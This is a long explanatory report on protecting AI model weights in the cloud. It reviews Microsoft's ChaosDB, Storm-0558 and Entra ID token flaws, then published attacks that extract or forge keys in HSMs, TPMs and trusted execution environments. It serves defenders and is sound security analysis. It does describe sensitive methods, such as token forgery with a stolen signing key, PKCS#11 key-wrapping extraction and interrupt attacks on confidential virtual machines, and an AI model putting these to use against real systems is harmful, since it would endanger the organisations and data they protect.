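A developer can separate its accounts, restrict its administrators and write a strict key policy, but it still relies on the cloud provider to correctly identify who is making each request. Between 2021 and 2025, three serious weaknesses that customers had not caused came to light in Microsoft's systems. Researchers found two, in a database service and in the login system, apparently before anyone abused them. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had already used the other to read the email of senior American officials.

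### ChaosDB: the keys to other customers' databases

In August 2021, researchers at the security firm Wiz disclosed that they could reach other customers' databases through a flaw in Azure Cosmos DB, a database service in Microsoft's cloud. They named the flaw ChaosDB. According to Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo, the researchers got in through a notebook feature for analysing data, which Microsoft had switched on by default for new users that February. There they obtained tokens and certificates meant for Microsoft's internal services. These gave them administrative access to databases across regions, including the primary keys, which let the holder read and change everything in a database.

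A database decrypts its files for anyone who presents a valid primary key, so encrypting the stored data would have made no difference. Unlike Capital One, which could have reduced its firewall's permissions, a Cosmos DB customer had no faulty permission to remove. Accepting connections only from the customer's own network, as Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo recommend, might have blocked an outsider with a stolen primary key, but it is less clear that this would have stopped someone who held the service's internal certificates.

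Microsoft disabled the notebook feature for everyone and told customers to replace their primary keys immediately. There was no evidence that anyone besides the researchers had used the flaw. But customers had to replace the keys themselves, and any who missed the advice kept using a key that an outsider could have copied.

### Storm-0558: forged logins with a key from 2016

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a short digital pass that identifies the user. The identity system signs the token with a private key, and other services check the signature with the matching public key. If *m* is the content of the token, *s* the private signing key and *v* the public key, the signature is

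$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(s, m)$$

and a service accepts the token if Verify(*v*, *m*, *σ*) succeeds. The check establishes only that whoever made the token had *s*. Someone who has stolen *s* can put any user's name into *m*, and needs neither that user's password nor their phone.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into Exchange Online mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the board, a panel of officials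 and industry experts, to study major incidents.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for old keys, so the seven-year-old key was still valid when the hackers used it.

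That key should have opened only consumer accounts. But Microsoft had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart. Its hosted email service, Exchange Online, therefore accepted the consumer key for business accounts too, so the hackers could open essentially any mailbox on it. The key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, though Microsoft was confident that the hackers had used it only for email.

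#### Discovery by a customer

The State Department's security team noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual mailbox access. The alert needed a detailed log that Microsoft sold as part of a premium licence, which few if any other victims had bought.

The department contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Microsoft first suspected ordinary causes such as stolen passwords, and realised on 26 June that someone was forging tokens. The Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, but does not explain why this came before the discovery. The Commerce Department learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft, but could not examine the earlier activity properly because it had no premium licence and Microsoft had therefore not collected the detailed logs.

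The Board recommended that cloud providers supply such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. AI developers need these logs too, because they can watch for unusual requests to read or decrypt their weights, but when the fault is in the provider's systems, they can see only what the provider chooses to record and share.

#### How the key got out

When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had still not established how or when the hackers took the key. The company's investigators had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer.

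In September 2023, Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left the key in a crash dump, a saved copy of a program's memory. It believed staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November, but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

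In its corrected account, Microsoft still favours a version of the theory, in which operational errors let the key leave the signing environment. Microsoft knows that Storm-0558 got into its corporate network through the device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had acquired, and was there between April and August 2021. It has no direct evidence connecting that intrusion to the stolen key. The Board also left open whether the hackers had taken other keys.

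Microsoft could cancel the stolen key, but because it was not certain how the key got out, it could not show that it had closed that route. The uncertainty also makes it harder to judge which new protections would have worked.

#### Where Microsoft kept the key

The Board doesn't name the system that stored the key, but the public evidence strongly suggests it was software, not an HSM. The Board found that Microsoft had "insufficiently protected" its consumer key material. It recommended isolated storage, with dedicated HSMs where feasible, as one of several practices that would each have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. Microsoft's leading theory also requires that the key could end up in a program's ordinary memory, which wouldn't happen with a non-exportable key in an HSM.

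Storm-0558 therefore gives quite a good reason to use an HSM, and little evidence that HSMs fail. Even without an HSM, replacing keys regularly would have limited the damage. If the hackers took the key during the 2021 intrusion, they had held it for 21 to 25 months by May 2023. Under the monthly replacement that the Board suggests, the key would have stopped working long before then.

The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, also credited Microsoft with significant effort to modernise old systems and improve basic security (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

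### Moving the signing keys into hardware

Microsoft has since changed how it protects signing keys as part of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme. In September 2024, its security chief, Charlie Bell, announced that Azure Managed HSM now generated, stored and automatically replaced the keys for both consumer and business tokens, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

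Microsoft next worked to protect the service that uses those keys. Its *Securing our future* (2025) reported in April 2025 that the company had moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines and was moving the one for Entra ID, its login system for organisations. Almost two years after the intrusion, Bell said that each improvement helped against the methods "that we suspect the actor used", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

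The HSM protects the signing key, and the confidential virtual machine protects the memory of the service that uses it. According to Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* (November 2026), the problem is that a signing service often shares a host with logging and networking programs that never need its key. A confidential virtual machine does not help if a bug in the signing service causes it to request the HSM's signature on a token for the wrong person.

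By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95% of the virtual machines that sign Entra ID tokens to confidential computing. If the remaining 5% can use the same keys as the others, an intruder needs to break into only one of those remaining machines to use those keys.

The summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) gives no newer figure for signing keys. It lists three of the programme's objectives as having met their targets and another three as close, but doesn't identify them. The accompanying post, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), puts the isolation of credentials across internal boundaries at 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. This isolation should make it harder for an intruder in one part of Microsoft's systems to find a credential that works in another.

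Microsoft has also begun building its own HSM chips into Azure's servers, which it says avoids the delay of contacting a separate device. The Board had conceded that traditional HSMs might not be practical at every scale, so the built-in chips could remove an obstacle to keeping frequently used keys in hardware.

All of these figures come from Microsoft itself. The Board wanted CISA to check each year which protections the major providers use and to publish the results. Customers could rely on those results much more than on a provider's own progress reports.

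### The Entra ID flaw: any user in any customer's directory

In July 2025, ten months after Microsoft announced the move to HSMs, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to impersonate its customers' administrators without stealing a signing key. Entra ID keeps each organisation's users, groups and permissions in a separate directory. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema describes a flaw that would have given an outsider control of almost any of these directories.

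The flaw involved "Actor tokens", undocumented tokens that let one Microsoft service act on a user's behalf when it contacts another. An older interface to Entra ID failed to check which customer's directory such a token came from. With one token from a test directory, Mollema could have acted as any user in another organisation's directory, including a Global Administrator, who controls all of it. He tested this only on directories he had permission to use. The separate clouds Microsoft runs for some governments were probably out of reach from the public cloud, because they have their own signing keys.

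Customers could not have prevented this with stricter login rules, because the rules did not apply to these tokens. Using the flaw to read a directory would have left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes would usually have appeared there, but they would have looked like the work of a real administrator unless the security team knew what oddities to look for.

#### From the directory to the key vault

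According to Mollema, the access could have extended to "any resource hosted in Azure", because Global Administrators can give themselves rights over their organisation's Azure subscriptions. That should include key vaults, which are Azure resources, although Mollema does not name them or report testing one.

An intruder with those rights could presumably have assigned himself a role that allows decryption and then used the vault to decrypt a model's data key. Azure Managed HSM's separate roles would have made it harder to reach, but an intruder who controlled the directory could have taken over the identities that hold those roles. In either case, the wrapping key would have stayed in its HSM. The changes to roles or identities would probably have appeared in the audit logs, where an alert security team might have noticed them.

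#### Three days to a fix

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025. Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July and added further restrictions on Actor tokens on 6 August. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response centre told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse. That finding depends on Microsoft's internal records, which outsiders cannot check, and customers had no logs of their own to compare them with.

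The quick fix shows an advantage of the cloud, because Microsoft protected every customer by changing its own systems, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft was also more open than providers used to be. The Board had criticised providers for often not publishing flaws that they could fix without customers' help. Microsoft counts 53 published notices of such flaws between January and November 2025.

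Removing internal identities with excessive privileges takes longer. In July 2025, a Microsoft security executive said the company had dealt with more than 1,000 cases of high-privilege applications, The Stack reported. By November, Microsoft considered its programme to reduce such privileges 78% complete. Mollema objects that Microsoft has not disclosed how many of its services still use Actor tokens.

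The Board's recommendations after Storm-0558 would have had mixed success against this flaw:

| Practice the Board recommends | Against a stolen signing key, as in Storm-0558 | Against the Entra ID flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys in HSMs or similar isolated storage | Makes the key much harder to copy | No help, since nobody needed to copy a key |
| Automatic replacement of keys, for example monthly | Limits how long a stolen key works | No help, since an attacker could request a current token |
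| Separate keys for each customer | Limits a stolen key to one customer | Would help if the older interface checked which customer's key had signed the token |
| A record of every token issued | Exposes a forged token, because it has no record | Would help only if it covered the part of the token that named the user, which services created without contacting Entra ID |
| The same checking software in every service | Would help keep consumer keys out of business accounts | Would help if the older interface used it and it compared the directories |

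The right-hand column is an inference from Mollema's description, because the Board wrote its recommendations more than a year before the flaw became known. On that reading, better key storage would not have helped. The practices that might have helped all concern what a service checks before it accepts a token. Microsoft had also made progress on these checks. By November 2025, its standard software was checking more than 94% of the Entra ID tokens used within the company.

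### An unsupported report of keys taken from a cloud HSM

Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo write that in 2023, attackers exploited flaws in the programming interface of "a major cloud provider" to extract keys from its cloud HSM. If true, this would be more alarming for AI developers than anything Microsoft has disclosed, because an HSM's main purpose is to keep keys inside it.

The paper names no provider, customer or attacker, cites no source for the incident, and does not include it among its case studies. Elsewhere it cites a Wiz report about attackers who found credentials in exposed software build systems and used them to reach services backed by HSMs. Such access can let attackers use a key without extracting it, and the paper concludes that attackers don't need to tamper with secure chips.

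The paper may be giving a garbled account of the Storm-0558 intrusion, which also involved a major provider and a stolen key in 2023, but the two incidents differ in almost every other respect. The Storm-0558 hackers stole a key that belonged to Microsoft's login system, not a customer's encryption key, and used it to forge logins and read email. The key was very likely outside any HSM. Nobody has established that a programming interface was involved in the theft.

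Without a named provider or a source, the claim deserves almost no trust. Even if an incident were confirmed, the keys might have been exportable, in which case the HSM itself need not have failed.

### A forged identity at the key service

Suppose an AI developer keeps its encrypted weights and wrapping key with the same cloud provider, and a flaw like the one in Entra ID lets an intruder pass as the developer's administrator without any employee losing a password or clicking on a bad link. The intruder can then change the key policy and get the data key, just like someone who has taken over a real administrator's account.

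Neither the HSM that holds the provider's signing keys nor the one that holds the developer's wrapping key prevents this, because the intruder has not copied a signing key and does not need to copy the wrapping key.

An HSM gives more protection to a signing key than to a wrapping key. With a copy of a signing key, Storm-0558 could forge tokens on its own computers for as long as Microsoft's services accepted the key. If the key had been in an HSM, an intruder would have had to break into the signing service, or trick it into signing, for every new token. Tokens expire (an Actor token lasted 24 hours), so the intruder would have lost access soon after being shut out by the provider.

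When a wrapping key encrypts the data key, an intruder needs only one successful request to get the data key decrypted, and keeps it even if the provider fixes its login system an hour later.

Some of the developer's own safeguards can fail along with the provider's login system. If two people must approve a change to the key policy and both log in through the affected directory, an intruder who can impersonate one can probably impersonate the other. Security keys and strong passwords don't help if a forged token lets the intruder skip the login.

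A check that does not depend on the provider's identity records would help. The clearest example is an external key manager that verifies attestations, provided that its administrators use logins separate from the provider's. Otherwise the same forged identity might be able to change the key manager's rules.

### What other providers can fairly say

Amazon or Google could object that these failures were Microsoft's and not the cloud's in general. The Board's finding that other major providers had redesigned their login systems after Operation Aurora gives that argument considerable support. Operation Aurora was a 2009 hacking campaign that hit Google and more than two dozen other companies, and Google's Threat Analysis Group has linked it to Storm-0558.

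Google now records tokens when it issues them, where possible, so that it can reject one it never issued. AWS gives each user or role unique keys and derives narrower signing keys from them. Each signature authorises only one action. Oracle requires every customer to have its own pair of keys. These designs make it much less likely that one stolen key could open every customer's account. But the Board based its descriptions on meetings with the companies and doesn't report having tested the systems.

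AWS can also point to Nitro, which it says gives its operators no way into a customer's server, and to NCC Group's review of its claims. If the design works as described, it is much better than a company rule against looking at customers' data, because an intruder who takes over an operator's account still can't get into customers' servers.

This would close off an important route to the weights, in which someone at the provider, or someone with an employee's credentials, reads the decrypted model from a server's memory. Microsoft runs its signing services in confidential virtual machines for a similar purpose.

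But an intruder who uses a customer's identity does not need operator access. Paige Thompson took data from Capital One using the bank's own role, and someone who forged an administrator's token would also appear to be the customer. The no-access guarantee covers the provider's operators, and a developer has to ask separately how the provider verifies that a request comes from the developer.

Outside reviews also go out of date. The notebook feature behind the ChaosDB flaw was turned on by default only six months before Wiz disclosed the flaw, so a careful review of Cosmos DB in January 2021 could easily have missed it.

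## HSMs and TPMs whose own protection failed

Researchers have extracted every key from one certified HSM model and recovered keys from several kinds of TPM, though neither Paige Thompson nor the Storm-0558 hackers are known to have broken an HSM. Some of the researchers' attacks require hours of undisturbed physical access to the hardware, while others work from a compromised server or over a network. The remote attacks are more worrying for a cloud customer, because an intruder who has administrative control of a cloud usually can't get into its data centres.

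### Flaws in HSMs

In 2019, researchers at the French cryptocurrency company Ledger extracted all the keys from an HSM made by a major vendor. An attacker would need control of the server that housed the HSM, but not a login for the HSM itself. The researchers could also make future keys predictable and install a backdoor that survived a full update of the device's software. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities.

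CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer emergency team, identifies the device as Gemalto's SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2. The vendor fixed the flaws with a firmware update. But an update would not remove a backdoor that was already installed, and CERT-EU thought that HSMs in critical infrastructure could plausibly contain one, though it did not report an actual case.

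A thief who copied a wrapping key this way could decrypt data keys on his own computer, where no KMS could refuse or log the request. He could also decrypt any data key the developer later wrapped with the same key, so changing the data keys would not help unless the developer also replaced the wrapping key.

In a cloud, the provider owns the server that houses a shared HSM. An intruder with administrator rights in a developer's account can send requests to the KMS but should not be able to run programs on that server. To do that, the intruder would first need to exploit a flaw in the provider's own systems, such as ChaosDB. CERT-EU notes that Amazon and Google use HSMs in their cloud services, but does not claim that either used this model.

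Ledger also says such flaws can last because independent researchers seldom test HSMs, which are expensive and sit in secure locations. This HSM ran a Linux kernel from 2009. Ledger expects security to vary widely between vendors, and even between one vendor's models, so its result doesn't mean that AWS's or Google's HSMs have similar flaws. But the lack of published flaws in a model is weak evidence that it has none.

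#### A configuration that lets keys out

Programs often communicate with HSMs through PKCS#11, a standard set of commands. One command wraps a key, or encrypts it under another key, so that its owner can back it up or move it. Another decrypts ordinary data. If the owner allows the same key to both wrap and decrypt, a caller may be able to extract other keys from the HSM in usable form. Ledger counts this among the standard's "weaknesses by design", along with obsolete ciphers.

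The caller needs only a login that can use the badly configured key. No firmware update can fully solve the problem, because the HSM is working as its owner configured it. The owner has to keep the two permissions apart and mark sensitive keys as non-exportable. A developer who rents a dedicated HSM to keep cloud administrators away from the wrapping key must do this too.

#### EUCLEAK

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in the cryptographic library that Infineon supplies with its security chips. Someone with physical access to a chip can measure its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and then recover a private key used for elliptic-curve signatures, a common type of digital signature. The attack requires expensive equipment and considerable skill. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the security firm NCC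 Group's subsequent work on reproducing it.

One affected device was the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM. According to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024), an attacker would need physical possession of the HSM and a login that allowed signing with the targeted key. Yubico rated the flaw's severity 4.9 out of 10. It replaced Infineon's library with its own in version 2.4.0, which it announced in September 2024, less than five months after NinjaLab's report. Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates on devices it has sold and had no replacement programme, so owners of older devices had to buy new ones, switch to another type of signing key or keep the device locked away.

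EUCLEAK recovers signing keys, so it could expose the key an AI developer uses to sign approved software for its TEEs, if that key is on an affected device. It would not reveal a wrapping key that only encrypts data keys.

#### Opening the box without a trace

The most recent finding concerns three Entrust HSMs, the nShield Connect XC, 5c and HSMi. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59693* describes how someone with physical access could open the case without leaving evidence and gain debug access to the board that manages the chassis. It does not report that anyone extracted a key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10, which seems too high for an attack that requires opening the case.

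Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) tells customers to install a software update and notes that certification rules already require a physically secure site. This response is reasonable for an HSM in a locked room, but less reassuring for one that someone could have opened during shipping or repair, when an intact tamper seal is the owner's main evidence that nobody did. The Cloud Security Alliance advises keeping a chain of custody from manufacture to disposal, but a cloud customer has to trust the provider to do this.

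### Flaws in TPMs

#### ROCA: a private key from a public one

ROCA required no access to the device. An RSA key pair, used for encryption or signatures, is based on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The public key contains their product:

$$N = p \times q$$

The owner can publish *N* because finding *p* and *q* from it should take impossibly long. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reported that an Infineon library generated primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to find from *N*.

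*Public disclosure*, from the university's cryptography centre, CRoCS, estimated that recovering a 1024-bit private key would cost $40 to $80. Recovering a 2048-bit key, a common size, would cost $20,000 to $40,000 and take about 141 processor-years, or 51 days on 1,000 processors. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives a lower average of about 50 processor-years, based on later results from the researchers. By either estimate, recovering a key would cost much less than training a frontier model.

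The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, including some in TPMs, and thought the true number might be hundreds of times higher. SecurityWeek reported that Estonia decided to suspend roughly 760,000 national ID cards. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reported that Estonian officials had found no sign of identity theft.

Microsoft, Google and several computer makers released updates that stopped chips from generating more weak keys, but owners also had to replace their existing ones. If a developer had wrapped a data key with a weak 2048-bit RSA key, anyone with the public key and the encrypted data key could have used rented computers to decrypt the data key. The attack would have sent no requests to the TPM, so the owner would have seen no sign of it.

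#### TPM-FAIL: a signing key from a stopwatch

A TPM should protect its keys even from someone who has taken over the computer's operating system. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) showed that two widely used TPMs failed to do this. The time each TPM took to produce an elliptic-curve signature depended slightly on a secret number, so the researchers could recover the private key by timing enough signatures.

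| TPM | Access | Signatures measured | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator rights on the computer | About 1,300 | Under 4 minutes |
| STMicroelectronics chip | Administrator rights on the computer | 40,000 | About 80 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM in a VPN server | A network connection to the server | 45,000 | About 5 hours |

The five-hour figure comes from The Register. A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected part of the computer's processor chips, so the manufacturer can often fix it with an update. Intel issued one in November 2019. STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version of its chip, and the researchers confirmed that it resisted their attacks.

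TPM-FAIL also reported that the signing time of an Infineon TPM varied, but found no way to exploit it. The EUCLEAK flaw, published nearly five years later, comes from a calculation in Infineon's library that takes a different amount of time depending on a secret value. If this is the same variation that TPM-FAIL reported, certification laboratories missed a public hint of the flaw.

#### faulTPM: everything in the TPM

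A TPM can seal a key, which means encrypting it so that only the same TPM can recover it, and only if the computer has started with approved software. The TPM keeps its record of that software in registers. Before each component runs, the computer sends the TPM a measurement *m* of it, and the TPM updates a register *r*:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{Hash}(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The symbol ‖ joins the two values. Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, malicious software that starts later can't erase its own measurement or restore the earlier value. The TPM releases the sealed key only if the registers match the values its owner chose.

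Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) bypassed this check on AMD's firmware TPM in *faulTPM*. With two to three hours of physical access and less than $200 of equipment, they obtained the TPM's complete internal state and decrypted a disk protected by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. No update can fully fix the processors they tested, because the weakness is in the hardware. The attack also recovers a secret that never changes, so someone who had the computer briefly before delivery could return later and decrypt its disk in about 15 minutes.

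A PIN helps only if it is strong. The researchers estimate that guessing a four-digit PIN would take 3.5 days with a working separate TPM chip, which limits the number of attempts, but only half a second after their attack. A good 20-character passphrase would still take about two years to guess. But a passphrase is little use for a fleet of inference servers, since someone would have to type it every time a server restarted.

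### Virtual TPMs and the hypervisor

A vTPM on AWS, Azure or Google Cloud has no chip of its own, so the platform normally has to hold its keys and registers as data while the virtual machine runs and keep them safe when the machine stops. The cloud provider therefore holds the vTPM's state, even though the customer decides what to seal with it.

Moghimi and colleagues place cloud vTPMs inside the hypervisor's trust boundary. A vTPM still offers some protection if an intruder takes over the customer's operating system, because its state is held outside the virtual machine, but it offers little if the intruder controls the hypervisor. The intruder could then read the vTPM's keys directly, or alter its registers so that it reported approved startup software that had never run.

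This also affects attested key release. At AWS, for example, the vTPM produces a server's attestation and the Nitro hypervisor signs it. The KMS can detect an altered operating system, but it can't detect a hypervisor that signs a false attestation. The risk is smaller if Nitro keeps out even AWS's own operators, as AWS says it does.

One remedy is to run the vTPM inside a TEE, as Azure does on its confidential virtual machines. Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo describe SvTPM, a 2019 design that does this to keep the hypervisor away from the vTPM's state. They cite evaluations in which enclosing a vTPM improved its confidentiality, but warn that it slows performance and adds the work of managing many enclaves. The vTPM's security then depends on the TEE's. Jacob and colleagues, for example, got the contents of AMD's firmware TPM by attacking the protected processor it ran in.

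#### Heckler

*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a malicious hypervisor can break into a confidential virtual machine through interrupts, the signals that tell an operating system to deal with an event. A hypervisor has to deliver these signals, and the researchers timed them to disturb programs inside the machine. They bypassed the password check in two common Linux programs and gained full administrator rights on machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, two leading TEEs for whole virtual machines.

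AMD's SEV-SNP was more exposed than Intel's TDX. Twelve kinds of interrupt could affect a running program on AMD's hardware, compared with one on Intel's. A Linux update dealt with the one they shared, but the others remained unfixed on AMD as of March 2024.

Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo cite Heckler as an attack on workloads protected by vTPMs, but the Heckler paper mainly demonstrates attacks on login software and does not describe stealing a vTPM's keys. Such an attack could still expose model weights without those keys. The hardware measures a confidential machine before it starts, so a machine could pass attestation, receive the data key and decrypt the weights before the hypervisor attacked it. An intruder who then gained administrator rights inside the machine could copy the weights from memory.

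The researchers could not have gained administrator rights this way on a loader with no login software. That supports Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice to include only what the loader needs, although a different interrupt might make another program misbehave.

### Choosing between an HSM and a TPM

With either device, an inference server eventually holds the data key, because a TPM unseals it for the operating system just as a KMS returns it to the server. The operating system must then control access to the data by itself, as Jacob and colleagues explain. The two devices differ more in the rules they can enforce before releasing the key and in what a thief gains by breaking one.

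| | HSM | TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Who depends on it | Many servers, often the whole fleet | One server |
| Rules it can enforce | Who may use a key and for what, and whether several people must approve | Which startup software must be running, and sometimes a PIN |
| What it does not know | Whether the server asking has been compromised, unless something checks an attestation | Whether software has been compromised since startup |
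| What a thief gets by breaking it | Every key in it, which may cover all the developer's models | That server's keys, which cover any model the server can load |

The Cloud Security Alliance says that HSMs can enforce split knowledge, in which no one person has enough information to complete a sensitive operation. They can also separate auditors' duties from administrators'. These controls suit a wrapping key that many servers need, because the developer can set the rules and withdraw a server's access from one place.

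A TPM limits the damage to one computer, which is useful for a fleet of laptops that each hold different data. It is much less useful when hundreds of servers run the same model. If each server has the data key sealed in its own TPM, a thief needs to break only one TPM and can choose the easiest to reach. Sealing also makes it harder to withdraw access after a break-in, because the developer has to deal with each server's sealed copy separately.

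An HSM is therefore the better place for the wrapping key, and a TPM is better at supplying evidence about a server before the KMS releases the data key. Flaws such as TPM-FAIL can undermine that evidence too. Moghimi and colleagues recovered a key from Intel's TPM in 1.5 minutes using the command that signs a server's startup record. An intruder with a TPM's attestation key and credentials that the KMS accepted could sign a false record and pass off a malicious server as an approved one.

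### What FIPS certification tests

Several of these devices held respected security certificates when researchers broke them. The certificates were issued under Common Criteria, an international system that grades the depth of an evaluation by "EAL" numbers, or under the US government's FIPS 140.

| Device | Certificate | What the evaluations missed |
|---|---|---|
| SafeNet ProtectServer | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 | Software flaws that exposed every key to the server housing it |
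| Infineon chips with ROCA | FIPS 140-2, and up to Common Criteria EAL5+ | RSA primes with an exploitable structure |
| STMicroelectronics TPM | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 and Common Criteria EAL4+ | Signing times that revealed the private key |
| Infineon chips with EUCLEAK | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level | Emissions that revealed the private key |

Evaluators have sometimes missed flaws that were within their remit. The Common Criteria profile for TPMs expressly covered timing attacks, yet the STMicroelectronics chip passed. The EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for 14 years. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's federal security office apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates with updated software.

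In the FIPS scheme, independent laboratories test a module and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the programme's website, reports more than 1,000 active modules. According to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), the tests check whether the module implements approved algorithms correctly, can erase its keys, tests itself at startup and, from Level 2 upward, resists or responds to tampering. They do not cover the program that calls the module, the rules about who may use a key or the people who hold the administrators' cards. The tests therefore miss nearly everything that went wrong at Capital One, as well as any edit to a key policy.

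The current standard, FIPS 140-3, also has a section on side channels such as timing and emissions, according to Encryption Consulting's *FIPS 140-3*. That section addresses attacks like TPM-FAIL, but it doesn't apply to every module. The Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, has an active FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 1 that lists both physical security and side-channel resistance as not applicable. The certificate also gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside the module. A customer who wants a tamper-resistant HSM therefore has to check the certificate's level and exceptions, because software can also be FIPS 140-3 validated.

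A certificate also applies to one version in one configuration. An HSM vendor's sales engineer, quoted in 808bits, estimated that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled devices turn FIPS mode off. The real figure could be quite different, but any customer who turns it off is no longer running the configuration that the laboratory tested.

Certification can also delay security fixes. When Yubico published its EUCLEAK advisory, the corrected version of its FIPS-certified YubiKey was still going through validation. Customers who needed a certificate had to choose between a certified key with a known flaw and a repaired key that was not yet certified. Yubico's small HSM received a FIPS 140-3 certificate in 2026, which Yubico (2026) announced that June.

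Certification is still useful. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, on the blog Unmitigated Risk, argues that the practical purpose of certification is to keep important keys away from applications and from everyone who can administer the host. That barrier is worthwhile, and a vendor who can't meet the standard is a poor choice for protecting a frontier model. But a laboratory's certificate doesn't let customers examine the HSM's code, as the title of another post on the blog, *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, suggests.

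#### The end of FIPS 140-2

*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026. NIST had announced years earlier that modules with these certificates could go into new systems until that date. The change mainly affects purchasing. *FIPS 140-2 Expiration* notes that existing systems do not automatically become unusable.

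The deadline is a good reason for a developer to ask which HSM models hold its wrapping keys, which firmware they run and when someone last tested them. The deadline does not itself make an HSM less secure, and replacing one in a hurry could introduce new mistakes. Customers of AWS KMS have less to do, because its HSMs are already validated under FIPS 140-3.

### Laboratory attacks and known breaches

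Researchers have successfully attacked key hardware many times, but very few victims are known. Estonia found no misuse of its ID cards after ROCA, and neither Ledger nor CERT-EU reported that criminals had used the SafeNet flaws. CISA recorded no exploitation of EUCLEAK, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024), but it made that assessment on the day the flaw became public.

Failures of identity and policy have had many more victims than failures of the hardware itself. Thompson stole data from at least 30 AWS customers using credentials that the customers' own settings had exposed, and Storm-0558 used forged logins to read mail at 22 organisations.

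The comparison is somewhat unfair to identity systems, because thefts from them are easier to discover. Using a stolen role leaves requests in a log. Someone who recovers a private key through ROCA does the work away from the victim's computers, and a backdoor in an HSM could remain undetected for years. An intelligence agency with a working attack would also have good reason to keep it secret. The lack of known victims is therefore better evidence about ordinary criminals than about the state hackers that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

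An intruder who can rewrite a key policy has no reason to spend months looking for a flaw in an HSM. A developer should therefore close that route first, and then address flaws in the hardware. But if its cloud administrators can no longer decide who may use the key, and every decryption requires attestation, breaking the HSM, the TPM or the TEE might be the easiest way left to get the weights.

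## Physical attacks on confidential computing, 2025 and 2026

Attested key release is only as reliable as the chip's signature on the attestation. Anyone who copies the chip's signing key can claim to be running the approved software and obtain the data key, even if the HSM that holds the wrapping key works correctly. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs, two of which yielded keys that could be used to forge attestations.

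### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

A server's main memory is on modules separate from the processor, so a TEE encrypts the data it keeps there. In all three attacks, researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and the memory.

At the end of September 2025, the Belgian university KU Leuven announced an attack called Battering RAM. The university's researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had used it to extract sensitive information from servers that used Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Battering RAM bypassed the software fixes that Intel and AMD had made in response to BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM's interposer turns malicious only after the server has finished its startup checks.

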